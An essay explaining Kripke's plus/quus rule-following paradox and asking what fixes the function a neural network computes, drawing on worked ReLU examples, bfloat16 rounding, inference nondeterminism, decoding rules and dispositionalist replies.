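# Kripke's rule-following paradox and what fixes which function a neural network computes

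## The plus and quus puzzle

The rule-following paradox is an argument in the philosophy of language that seems to show that nobody ever means anything by a word. The philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), a book on the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. His main example is the word "plus". Anyone who uses the word has worked out only finitely many sums. Those sums fit addition, but they also fit other functions that differ from addition for some numbers the person has never added. Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition and not one of these other functions.

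The same question arises for artificial neural networks. A network that learned to add from examples was trained on a limited number of sums, but it will produce some output for the rest. One might expect it to be easy to say which function the network computes, because engineers can read every number inside it, which nobody can do with a brain. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies Kripke's challenge directly to language models, with the training data in place of the speaker's past use of a word.

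### Networks, functions and rules

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. It consists of simple units in layers, loosely modelled on brain cells. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each of them by a number of its own (a weight), adds up the products along with one further number (a bias), and puts the total through some simple fixed operation, such as replacing anything negative with zero. For a unit with two inputs:

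output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights, b the bias and f the fixed operation. With both weights at 1 and the bias at 0, the inputs 68 and 57 give 125. With the first weight changed to 2, the same inputs give 193. A large network chains together a huge number of these steps, but its outputs still depend only on the input, the architecture (the layout of units and connections) and the weights, a term that commonly includes the biases.

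Developers set a neural network's weights by training instead of choosing each one. They start from arbitrary values and run examples through the network. When the output differs from the desired one, an algorithm adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary software engineering, where people write the instructions by hand. After training, developers usually freeze the weights. The network then produces an output for any input of the right form, including inputs that were not among the examples.

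A language model takes text as input. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines it as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one of the book's examples, a German sentence of 12 words becomes 27 tokens. In another, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The biggest models have a great many parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. Given the text "68 + 57 =", the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a separate step picks one. The network's answer to a sum therefore depends on how that step picks. The simplest method is to take the most likely token every time, so that each question gets one answer.

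A *function* pairs each input with one output, whatever procedure produces it. An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure for computing a function, and many algorithms can compute the same one. A child who counts out two heaps of marbles and a clerk who adds in columns and carries will reach the same totals, so correct totals reveal little about the algorithm. When Barman and colleagues gave the language model Qwen3-32B a written procedure for adding digit by digit, and asked for every step as well as the sum, the model got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right but wrote out the steps correctly in only 24 of those 90.

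A *rule* is a standard that sorts answers into correct and incorrect, including answers that nobody has given yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. If the rule is "add 2", continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with it, but 13, 19, 20 does not. Similarly, if a speaker means blue by "blue", the word is right for some things and wrong for others, and the speaker will never come across most of them.

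### The argument about 68 + 57

Suppose that a speaker has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and after working it out she says 125. A skeptic then suggests that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have said 5. On this suggestion, "plus" in her mouth has always stood for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

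x quus y = 5, otherwise

So 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as with addition, while 68 quus 57 is 5. The definition is odd, but it is as exact as that of addition. The choice of 57 is arbitrary. People have added larger numbers, but each person has only added numbers up to some size, and the skeptic can set the threshold above that. The skeptic can use any function that agrees with the intended one on all the cases considered so far and differs elsewhere, and there are infinitely many.

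The skeptic agrees that the sum of 68 and 57 is 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes whether "125" is the sum of the two numbers from whether it is the right reply to a question containing the speaker's word "plus". The skeptic disputes only the latter. *Kripkenstein*, a University of Notre Dame lecture, illustrates the difference between a symbol and what it stands for with 23, XXIII and the binary numeral 10111, which all stand for the same number. The puzzle is about what makes the sign "+" stand for one particular function, as each of those numerals stands for its number.

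Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every answer the speaker has given to a "plus" question agrees with quus as well as with addition.
2. If she meant addition and not quus, there was some fact about her that made this so.
3. There was no such fact.
4. Therefore she did not mean addition.

The first step is part of the story's setup. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* quotes Kripke as saying, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples". The second is hard to deny. A community could have adopted "+" as its sign for quus, and something must distinguish its members from us. The difference would also matter in practice. A shopper who bought two textbooks at $68 and $57 and concluded that she owed $5 would be speaking the truth if her "plus" meant quus. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third step. It does not show that she meant quus, because if no fact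 favors addition over quus, none favors quus over addition either.

Boghossian (1989) points out in *The Rule-Following Considerations* that Kripke argues for the third step by elimination, going through the facts that might have fixed the speaker's meaning and rejecting them one at a time. Such an argument fails if it overlooks a candidate or rejects one without good reason. Boghossian comes to believe that there are facts about meaning and that they do not reduce to facts of any other kind.

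Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's "as it struck Kripke", without endorsing it, and scholars dispute whether it was Wittgenstein's at all. In *Man as the Measure*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books, David Pears objected that for Wittgenstein the paradox results from the mistaken assumption that some standard in the mind must fix a word's meaning for every case. This dispute is about how to read Wittgenstein, and whether the argument is sound does not depend on it.

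### What the skeptic allows

Kripke's skeptic allows the speaker perfect recall of everything she has done and thought, and unlimited access to any other fact about her, including facts about her inner life. Kripke writes that there are "no limitations, in particular, no behaviorist limitations" on what she may cite. The puzzle therefore doesn't depend on poor memory or on how little anyone can observe of another mind. If she still can't find a fact that settles whether she meant plus or quus, the natural conclusion is that no such fact exists, rather than that she overlooked it. Most commentators therefore take the puzzle to be about what facts there are rather than what anyone can know, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees.

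People who hold a neural network's weights normally have something close to this total access, which is only imaginary for a human being. They can copy the weights, run the network on any input and record every intermediate number.

The speaker's most natural reply is that she learned a general instruction, not a list of examples. The instruction is, in Kripke's phrase, "engraved on my mind as on a slate", and it covers 68 and 57 along with all other numbers. It might be to add x and y by counting out x marbles, counting out y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting the lot. But the instruction contains the word "count", and she has counted only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps by "count" she meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it normally unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. Someone who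 follows the marble instruction by quounting gets 5 for 68 + 57.

Column addition has the same problem, because the written method uses words and signs ("carry", the digits, "the next column") that each have only a finite history of use. If the speaker explains those by a further instruction, the skeptic can question that instruction in the same way. If she insists that nobody could misread some instruction, she must explain why, which was the original question. The Notre Dame lecture adds the simpler objection that many people mean addition by "+" but could not state an algorithm for it.

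The reply also fails if the instruction was a thought never put into words. Boghossian reads Kripke as holding that a thought about how to use "plus" helps only if it already has a definite content, and that whatever gave it that content is open to the same challenge. So the doubt applies to beliefs and intentions as well as to language, and it applies to every other word, since the reasoning does not depend on numbers.

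So far the skeptic has questioned only what the speaker *meant* in the past, because the two of them need words they both understand now to state the challenge. The skeptic has considered all the facts about the speaker then, including her state of mind, and none of them made it true that she meant addition. The facts about her today are of the same sorts, so there is no reason to think they make it true that she means addition now. If there was no such thing as her meaning addition then, there is no such thing now, and she and the skeptic have been using words to which nobody attached a meaning. At this point, Kripke says, "the entire idea of meaning vanishes into thin air". He calls the result "insane and intolerable" and then develops, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way of living with the argument based on agreement within a community.

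### What an answer would have to do

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact that might refute the skeptic. The first, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *extensionality condition*, is that the fact must settle the right answer in every case. For addition, it must determine 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and the correct sum for numbers too long to write down. A candidate that settles only the cases someone has considered, or only those that anyone could ever consider, fails to rule out some quus-like function. Philosophers with otherwise very different views about meaning mostly accept this condition.

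The second is the *normativity condition*, which requires the fact to account for how the speaker ought to answer, not only how she will. Suppose she is tired, forgets to carry and is about to say 115. Because she means addition, 115 would be the wrong answer, even though meaning addition does not stop her from giving it. Kripke calls the relation between meaning and future action "normative, not descriptive".

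Philosophers dispute how much this second condition demands. Boghossian, in his 1989 paper, takes it to require that meaningful words have conditions of correct use, and that one can read those conditions off whatever gives a word its meaning. This is a modest demand, close to the first condition. Others take the condition to involve real obligations, so that a speaker who means addition has a duty to answer 125, though a number of critics deny that meaning imposes any such duties. Still other readers of Kripke take it to require guidance. On their reading, the fact that gives a word its meaning should be something the speaker can go by and can cite in defense of her answer, so that the answer is not arbitrary. This last version is the hardest to apply to a neural network, because it is far from obvious that reasons guide a network at all. The modest version applies easily, since one can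 ask of any output whether it was correct and what made it so.

Kripke considers a long series of candidates. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts at least ten, and his grounds for rejecting them come, very briefly, to these:

- The speaker's past answers fit quus exactly as well as they fit addition.
- Instructions that she gave herself consist of further words or thoughts, which the skeptic can reinterpret in turn.
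- Mathematical laws that hold for addition and fail for quus are strings of symbols too, and a deviant reading of the other symbols in them will make them fit.
- A mental image, say of a green patch for the word "green", leaves open how new things must resemble it to deserve the word.
- Her dispositions to respond run out before the numbers do, and they include dispositions to make mistakes.
- A machine that embodies the function she has in mind is finite and can break down, and nobody can tell a breakdown from normal running without first knowing which function it was supposed to compute.
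- An abstract meaning of the kind the logician Gottlob Frege believed in might single out addition, but then something about her finite mind would have to make it the case that she grasps that meaning and not a neighboring one.
- The simplicity of the addition hypothesis could be a reason to prefer it to its rivals, but only if there is already some fact for the hypotheses to be about.
- A special feeling of meaning plus, if there is one, contains no directions for answering 68 + 57.
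- A basic mental state of meaning addition, one that consists in nothing further, would be mysterious, since a finite mind would somehow have to contain an answer to every one of infinitely many questions.

These rejections are not equally secure. Boghossian regards the rejections of past use and feelings as beyond dispute and the rejection of dispositions as much more controversial, and much of the later literature is about dispositions. Kripke admits that the proposal of a basic mental state "may in a sense be irrefutable", though he also calls it desperate. A neural network is literally a machine, and it has obvious counterparts to several of the other candidates: a record of past outputs, dispositions to produce others, an internal mechanism that might amount to something like an instruction, and a training process that may favor simple functions.

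### Hume, Goodman and two kinds of gap

The puzzle superficially resembles one that David Hume raised in 1739. Hume argued that no reasoning can justify inferring the unobserved from the observed unless it takes for granted what it has to show, that the unobserved will resemble the observed. His problem is what entitles us to make predictions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow, assuming that there is, or will be, a fact about whether they are true.

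The American philosopher Nelson Goodman changed Hume's problem in a way that brings it much closer to Kripke's. A thing is *grue* if it is green before some chosen future time and blue after it. All the grass seen so far has been both green and grue. The same observations therefore support two conflicting predictions, and Goodman asked why we make one and never the other. Kripke noticed the resemblance and used "grue" to ask how anyone can tell that I did not always mean grue by "green". If I did, then after the chosen time I should call the sky "green" and no longer the grass. Ian Hacking's paper *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of "Grue"* (1993) compares the two questions.

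In Goodman's version, everyone knows what "green" and "grue" mean, and the doubt is about the color of grass. Looking at a lawn after the chosen time will settle it. Kripke's doubt is instead about what a speaker means by "green", and it remains even if everyone knows exactly what color the grass is and will be. If she still calls grass "green" after the chosen time, she may have meant green all along, or she may have meant grue and lost track of her own meaning. The skeptic makes the same argument about her reply of 125.

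*Underdetermination* is the failure of evidence to single out one hypothesis. *Indeterminacy* is the absence of any fact that would make one hypothesis true and its rivals false. If a coin lies under a cup, we can't tell from the evidence we have which side is up, but one side is, and more evidence could settle the question. Hamlet has no blood type, because Shakespeare never gave him one, so no amount of evidence could settle what it is. Goodman's riddle concerns underdetermination. Kripke's skeptic starts from underdetermination too, since the speaker's past sums fit two functions. The skeptic then grants the speaker all the evidence there could be and argues that the problem that remains is indeterminacy.

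Discussions of neural networks easily confuse Kripke's argument with Hume's. Barman and colleagues rightly separate the two, but the lesson they draw for testing language models is mostly about evidence, namely that success on a finite set of test questions does not establish that a model has acquired the rule. They also report that models that add almost perfectly at the lengths they were trained on fail badly on longer numbers, and they say the plus and quus problem predicts this failure. But Kripke's argument does not predict anyone's answers. The speaker in his example answers 125, the correct sum, and the skeptic's challenge still applies. A network's failure on long numbers is good evidence that it does not compute addition over those numbers, and we would expect to find such evidence if there is a fact about which function it computes.

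### Three questions about a network

Suppose developers train a small network on every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 56, 3,249 examples in all, and it learns them all. Every example fits both addition and quus. What will the network output for 68 and 57, and what should we then say about the network?

The first question is what the data show. Nobody can deduce the network's output for 68 and 57 from the training examples alone. Experience with similar networks may support a good guess, and running the network reveals the output for that one pair. Each further test rules out some rival functions but leaves others, so the data underdetermine the function, as is usual in testing.

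A different question is what *makes* it true that the network computes the function it does. Running every possible test would not answer this, because the tests are evidence of some further fact, and the question is what that fact is. It might be a fact about the network's weights, its dispositions to respond, or the mechanism inside it. The simplicity of one function may also matter, or the purposes of the people who built and use the network. If nothing determines which function the network computes, the skeptic is right, and "the function this network computes" refers to nothing.

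The last question is what makes an output correct. Suppose the network outputs 5. Its developers will call this an error, but the 3,249 examples are consistent with it, and someone who had wanted a quus machine would call the same output correct. A complete table of the network's outputs for every pair of numbers would show 5 in that row for both of them, so it couldn't settle who is right.

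## What a network's weights settle

The developers of the small network have its weights, so they do not have to guess from its answers to the 3,249 training sums whether it computes plus or quus. The weights complete the network's formula, and anyone who puts in 68 and 57 and does the arithmetic will get one number. The most direct reply to the skeptic is therefore that the missing fact, so hard to find in the speaker, is in a file on the developers' computer. Much of this reply is true, and two networks small enough to work through by hand show how much.

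### A plus network and a quus network

A single unit with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of 0 is enough for addition. For its fixed operation, take the one that turns negative numbers into 0, which engineers call ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"):

output = ReLU(x + y)

The total of two whole numbers from 0 upward is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and the unit outputs x + y.

A quus network has to detect that at least one of the numbers is 57 or more, and then output 5 instead of the total. Two ReLU units are enough to check x:

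a = ReLU(x − 56) − ReLU(x − 57)

If x is 56 or less, both terms are 0. At 57 the first term is 1 and the second is still 0, and for every larger number the first exceeds the second by exactly 1. So a is 0 for whole numbers below 57 and 1 from 57 on. Another two units do the same for y and produce b. When both numbers are large, a + b is 2, so one more unit caps it at 1:

g = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

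The last step is:

output = ReLU(x + y − 2000g) + 5g

For 20 and 30, a, b and g are all 0, and the output is 50. For 68 and 57, a is 12 − 11 = 1, b is 1 − 0 = 1, and g is 2 − 1 = 1. Since 125 − 2000 is negative, ReLU turns it into 0, and the output is the remaining 5. Switches like this are a standard device. For example, *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) contains a proof that a two-layer network can carry out a certain kind of "if" statement.

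The two networks agree on all 3,249 training sums, so only someone who can read their weights can tell them apart. One network contains two 1s, and the other also contains 56, 57, 2000 and 5. The training data fit both functions, but training produces one particular set of weights, which may fit only one of them. So in this case, we can't conclude that there is no fact about which function the network computes just because its past answers fit both.

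Hand-built networks are unusually easy to read. A trained network with the same outputs might spread the computation over hundreds of units with weights like 0.8137, and its developers could study them for weeks without recognizing quus. The philosopher Hintikka, in *The Rule-Following Problem Problem and Its Solution*, describes a similar difficulty in experimental science. A scientist who has plotted how one quantity depends on another may have the whole curve and still not know which mathematical function it represents. More measurements won't help, because the scientist is missing a piece of mathematics. Developers who can't recognize the function in their weights are in much the same position. There is a fact about which function it is, but they don't know it.

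The quus network also has a flaw that its designer could easily miss. For 1500 and 1500, g is 1 and the last step gives ReLU(3000 − 2000) + 5 = 1005, but the correct quus answer is 5. When either number is at least 57, the network outputs 5 only if the total is at most 2000. It therefore computes quus on a bounded range, but over all whole numbers it computes a function that is neither addition nor quus. Replacing 2000 with a million would extend the range but still leave it bounded.

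But the designer can remove the boundary altogether by replacing x in the last step with x − ReLU(x − 57), which equals x up to 57 and stays at 57 from then on, and doing the same with y. The total in the last step can then never exceed 114, and the formula gives 5 for every pair in which either number is 57 or more, however large. Mathematically, a short list of weights can therefore fix the value of quus for infinitely many pairs, though no physical machine can take in numbers of every size. The reply is attractive because it seems to meet the extensionality condition, which the speaker's past answers could not.

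### The arithmetic of the chip

The skeptic can reply that the formula contains a plus sign. If "+" stands for quus, then ReLU(x + y) is 5 for 68 and 57, and the plus network is a second quus network. If a person cited the formula as the instruction she was following, this reply would be the same move as reading "count" as "quount". But a chip runs the network by carrying out certain operations on the stored weights, not by interpreting the formula, and it does so whatever anyone means by "+". To find out what the network computes, we should look at what the chip does, which is not quite addition.

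Chips store the numbers in a neural network in floating-point formats, which are a binary version of scientific notation. A common one, bfloat16, uses 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits after the binary point. Higham (2020), in *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic*, puts its precision at about three decimal digits and notes that it contains only about 65,000 numbers. The gaps between them widen as the numbers grow. Bfloat16 has every whole number up to 256, only the even ones from there to 512, and nothing between 65,280 and 65,536.

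A sum that falls between two adjacent representable numbers has to be rounded to one of them. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) describes how two bfloat16 numbers are added. For 256 + 1, the procedure is as follows.

1. In binary, 256 is 1.0000000 × 2⁸ and 1 is 1.0000000 × 2⁰.
2. The chip shifts the smaller number until the exponents match, so 1 becomes 0.00000001 × 2⁸.
3. The sum is 1.00000001 × 2⁸, which is 257.
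4. The format has room for only seven binary places. The 1 in the eighth place is worth exactly half a unit of the seventh, so 257 lies midway between two available numbers, 256 and 258. In a tie the chip chooses the one whose last binary digit is even, which here is 256.

So 256 + 1 gives 256, and by the same rule 258 + 1 gives 260. More generally, *Collage* (2024) states that in this format, adding a small number to a large one changes nothing if the small number is less than half the gap at that point.

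Bfloat16 addition is a quus-like function. It agrees with ordinary addition on every pair of whole numbers whose total is at most 256, so someone who tested it only on whole numbers up to 56 would find no difference. Engineers chose the format to save memory and time, not to illustrate a philosophical problem.

Rounding can change which function the quus network computes. Suppose the chip rounds the result of every step to bfloat16, and the inputs are 316 and 10. The first unit computes 316 − 56 = 260, which bfloat16 can represent exactly. The second computes 316 − 57 = 259, which bfloat16 cannot represent, so the chip rounds it to 260. The difference is now 0 instead of 1, so the switch stays off and the network adds. The table compares four pairs of inputs, using the network in its original form, with 2000 in the last step.

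| x | y | x + y | x quus y | Quus network, exact arithmetic | Same weights, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 68 | 57 | 125 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 316 | 10 | 326 | 5 | 5 | 326 |
| 1500 | 1500 | 3000 | 5 | 1005 | 3008 |

The number format in the last row cannot represent 1500, so each input is rounded to 1504 before the network computes anything. The switch fails again, and the sum is 3008.

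These differences matter to people who try to prove that a network is safe. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish the theoretical network, which is a function over the real numbers, from the deployed network, which runs in a particular environment that includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations. They call the deployed network "a fundamentally different mathematical object" and support this by building networks whose weights classify inputs normally in one environment and wrongly in another. Every verification program they tried was vulnerable to this, because each proved its results about the theoretical network. The file that stores a network may not resolve the problem either. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), exchange formats such as ONNX, which developers use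 to pass networks between programs, leave out too many details of the implementation.

Proofs of what networks can do have similar problems. Barman and colleagues argue that even if transformers, the architecture behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, this does not give a model a general ability to follow rules. Some of the proofs also depend on exact arithmetic. One well-known construction has to look up a symbol by its position. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that with bfloat16 rounding, the construction fetches the symbol at position 6 instead of the one at position 7. In a 64-bit format, the same error occurs at position 7875.

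Rounding can also corrupt the output of a working language model. MegaBeam, a model for long documents, dropped the last digit of numbers it had to recall, giving 741811 for 7418118. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) traces the fault to bfloat16 rounding in the calculation that encodes each token's position in the text. To correct this, the developers ran only that calculation in 32 bits.

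So at least two functions are candidates for the one that a given set of weights fixes. Developers have the function over the real numbers in mind when they design a network and prove things about it. The rounded function is the right one for predicting what a particular machine will output. We can't tell from the weights whether the places where it departs from the real-number function count as errors.

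### Identical weights, different text

Rounding also makes the order of additions matter. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. A large network consists mostly of very long sums, and a chip may split such a sum in different ways, depending on which is fastest, so the same weights can produce different text for the same prompt.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article that the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025, reports a test of this. The company's engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of tokens, to 0, so that the program always took the most probable token. They still got 80 different texts, and the most frequent one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first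 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

This happens because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. No user can see or control how many others are sending requests. Many people instead blame the chip's parallel cores for finishing in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation because repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives the same bits every time. When the lab's engineers substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of them. The serving program SGLang now offers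 a similar mode, described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

Tiny differences have such visible effects because two tokens are sometimes almost equally probable. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four language models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run. On another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word on. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups in bfloat16, but did not vary in a 32-bit format.

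More recent measurements are consistent with this. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 choices, the top token changed 320 times in bfloat16, 45 times in another 16-bit format and never in 32 bits. Rerunning a text alone changed nothing. On Apple's graphics software, the same kind of operation gave identical bits with and without a batch. They conclude that the dependence on batch size comes from how engineers implement the operations and that floating-point arithmetic doesn't make it inevitable.

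A server like the one in the Feynman test does not compute a function from prompts alone to texts, since one prompt led to 80 different texts. If we count the other users' requests as part of the input, each input has one output, and someone with a record of the whole batch could reproduce all 80 texts. The weights alone don't determine the output, which also depends on the number format and the order of operations. An engineer can specify both, so this is not the skeptic's indeterminacy.

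### From probabilities to an answer

A language model's weights also leave open how to get from probabilities to an answer. Engineers call the method in the Feynman test greedy decoding. The usual alternative is to draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Even if we define the model's "real" answer as the most probable one, that definition is ambiguous when an answer is longer than one token.

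Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time. After "68 + 57 =" it gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.55 and the digit 5 a probability of 0.45. If it starts with 1, it continues with 2 with probability 0.6 and with 1 with probability 0.4, and in both cases it then writes 5 and stops. If it starts with 5, it stops there. The complete answers have these probabilities:

125: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33

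115: 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22

5: 0.45

Greedy decoding picks 1, then 2, then 5, so it outputs 125, the plus answer. A program that searches for the most probable complete answer outputs 5, the quus answer. Neither method involves chance, and both are reasonable readings of "the most probable answer". A program that samples at random will output each of the three answers some of the time.

The weights fix all the probabilities in this example (given the arithmetic), so they determine a function from texts to probabilities. To get a function from sums to answers, we also need a decoding rule, which is usually chosen by the company that runs the model or by its customers. If the rule involves random drawing, we can restore a function by treating the sequence of random numbers as a further input, as we did with the other users' requests. In practice, decoding therefore helps the skeptic no more than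 batch size did, because somebody has chosen the rule and we can find out which one it is. But a claim that a language model "computes addition" is incomplete unless it specifies the decoding rule.

### What the patterns stand for

Even after the developers have settled the number format, the order of operations and the decoding rule, the chip contains only patterns of bits, not numbers. The pattern 0100001010001000 stands for 68 in bfloat16 but 17,032 when read as an ordinary binary whole number. This is again the difference between a symbol and what it stands for, and here it gives the skeptic a stronger argument.

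Suppose, for simplicity, that the plus network uses exact arithmetic. Suppose also that some people use the same patterns for numbers as we do, except that they swap the patterns for 125 and 126, in both inputs and outputs. When they give the network 68 and 57, it outputs our pattern for 125, which they read as 126. Their readings match ours on all 3,249 training sums, since none of those sums is above 112. The same weights therefore compute addition under our code and a quus-like function under theirs.

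Some functions can't be obtained in this way. For example, no single code, used for both inputs and outputs, will make the plus network compute quus. 0 quus 0 is 0, so the code for 0 would have to equal twice itself, which means it must be 0. 57 quus 0 is 5, so adding 0 to the code for 57 would have to give the code for 5. Then 57 and 5 would have the same code and be indistinguishable.

If inputs and outputs can have separate codes, we can interpret the plus network as computing quus. Suppose we encode each number n as 2ⁿ. The sum of two such powers then identifies the two original numbers. For example, 40 is 2³ + 2⁵ and comes from no other pair. A table for decoding the output can therefore assign any value to each sum, including the quus value. But the table would then be computing quus, and it would be silly to credit the network with doing so. It seems fair to require that a code not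 do the computing itself.

That requirement rules out the powers of 2, but it is much less effective against the swap of 125 and 126, because the swap takes hardly any computing. It is reasonable to object that nobody uses the swapped code, but that objection relies on a fact about people, and the network's weights are the same whichever code its users adopt.

Language models face the same problem, even though they deal in written numerals rather than bare patterns. Their weights refer to tokens only by their place in a numbered list, and a separate file pairs each place with a piece of text. Swapping two entries in that file makes the same weights produce different text. Even if the file is fixed, a further convention has to connect the numeral "125" with the number 125. Because a language model has learned from text in which "125" appears in prices, dates and distances, a deviant reading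 would have to fit all of these uses as well. This makes a deviant reading much harder to construct, but not impossible, because the text is finite and the skeptic can also reinterpret the words around the numeral. The same coding problem arises when researchers match a network's inner states to the steps of an algorithm.

### What is left for the skeptic

A network's weights, together with its architecture, arithmetic and decoding rule, determine which bits a particular installation will output for any input it can take in. The argument that past answers fit many different rules does not undermine this, because we are not inferring the output from the sums used in training.

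Kripke's skeptic never denied that there are facts about what a speaker will say. Perhaps an ideal neuroscientist could calculate from the state of the speaker's brain that she was going to say 125. We would then know what sound she was about to make, but not whether 125 was the right answer given what she meant by "plus". The same is true of a network's weights, except that we really can read them and do the calculation.

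An engineer might answer that the function a network computes is just its mapping from input bit patterns to output bit patterns, and that there is nothing more to know. This view is consistent, and it is enough for many purposes. But it leaves no room for mistakes, because whatever the network outputs is by definition the value of the function it computes. On this view, if the quus network running in bfloat16 outputs 326 for 316 and 10, its designer has no grounds for calling that a fault.

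## Finite dispositions and infinite functions

The view that a network's function is just its mapping from inputs to outputs has a counterpart in the philosophy of language called *dispositionalism*, the view that a speaker's dispositions to respond fix what she means. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. For example, a lump of sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. In the simplest version of dispositionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a speaker means addition by "+" if she is disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum of x and y.

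Dispositions cover sums that have never been asked, as well as past answers. The speaker had never added a number as large as 57, but she was already disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57, not 5. The small network trained on 3,249 sums was likewise disposed to output some particular number for 68 and 57 before anyone tried it. Dispositionalism can therefore distinguish addition from quus as Kripke first defined it.

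### Numbers too large to add

Kripke responds by redefining quus so that it agrees with addition for all numbers "small enough for me to have any disposition to add them" and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that the speaker would die before she finished reading them. If someone asked her to add two of these, she would give neither the sum nor 5. Her dispositions therefore fit the new quus as well as they fit addition. The *finitude objection* is that a speaker has dispositions for only finitely many of the infinitely many pairs of numbers that addition covers.

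Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, calls such numbers inaccessible. He considers whether a shorter notation would help, since anyone can write 10 to the power of 100 in a few strokes. It would not help much, because there is still a largest number that a speaker can handle in that notation, and she would have to define the notation in words that already had a meaning.

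He also thinks the objection defeats a more cautious dispositionalism, which claims only that two speakers with exactly the same dispositions must mean the same thing, not that meaning addition *is* a disposition. If a speaker's dispositions don't determine an answer for the inaccessible numbers, they are compatible with her meaning either addition or quus, so the cautious claim fails too. Boghossian concludes that if only natural facts of this sort determine what we mean, then what we mean is indeterminate.

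### The glass and the tortoise

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions. A fragile glass would break if someone struck it with any of infinitely many combinations of place, angle and force. It would even break if struck on a planet of Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before anyone could get it there. Blackburn suggested that the speaker has similar extended dispositions, and that by "+" she means the function whose values she would reach by repeating procedures she is disposed to use, even if she would die before repeating them often enough.

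Boghossian accepts that finite things can have infinitely many dispositions, but denies that a disposition to add inaccessible numbers is among them. We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri without changing its physical make-up, but to imagine the speaker adding two inaccessible numbers, we have to give her a vastly larger brain and a much longer life. Kripke thought that nobody could know what she would do then, since she might go insane or start to follow some quus-like rule. Boghossian replies that our ignorance shows only that we can't assert dispositionalism yet, not that it is false. His own objection is that what the enlarged speaker would do doesn't show what the actual speaker is disposed to do. We don't say that a tortoise can overtake a hare because it would do so if it were much bigger and faster, or that a Volkswagen Golf can overtake a Bentley because it could with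 a Ferrari's engine.

C. B. Martin and John Heil offered another defense, arguing that a thing can have a disposition it would never show. Suppose a sorcerer is watching a fragile glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anyone drops it. The glass is still fragile before it is dropped. Similarly, the speaker may be disposed to add any numbers, even though her short life stops her from showing it. But the sorcerer is outside the glass, whereas the limits on the speaker's memory and attention are part of her. Boghossian takes this point from Toby Handfield and Alexander Bird. It seems right about human beings, but whether it applies to a machine depends on how the machine is built.

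### Small steps, repeated

People can add two long numbers column by column, without taking in both numbers at once. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, discusses a version of Blackburn's idea that Neil Tennant developed from a suggestion by Jon Cogburn. A speaker who meets 7 and 5 in a column writes 2 and carries 1. If the next column has 6 and 1, she adds the carried 1 and writes 8. She does this the same way wherever the columns are in the sum. The combinations of two digits and a carry are few enough to list on one page, so her dispositions cover all of them. On this view, these dispositions fix what she means, and she needs no separate dispositions for large sums.

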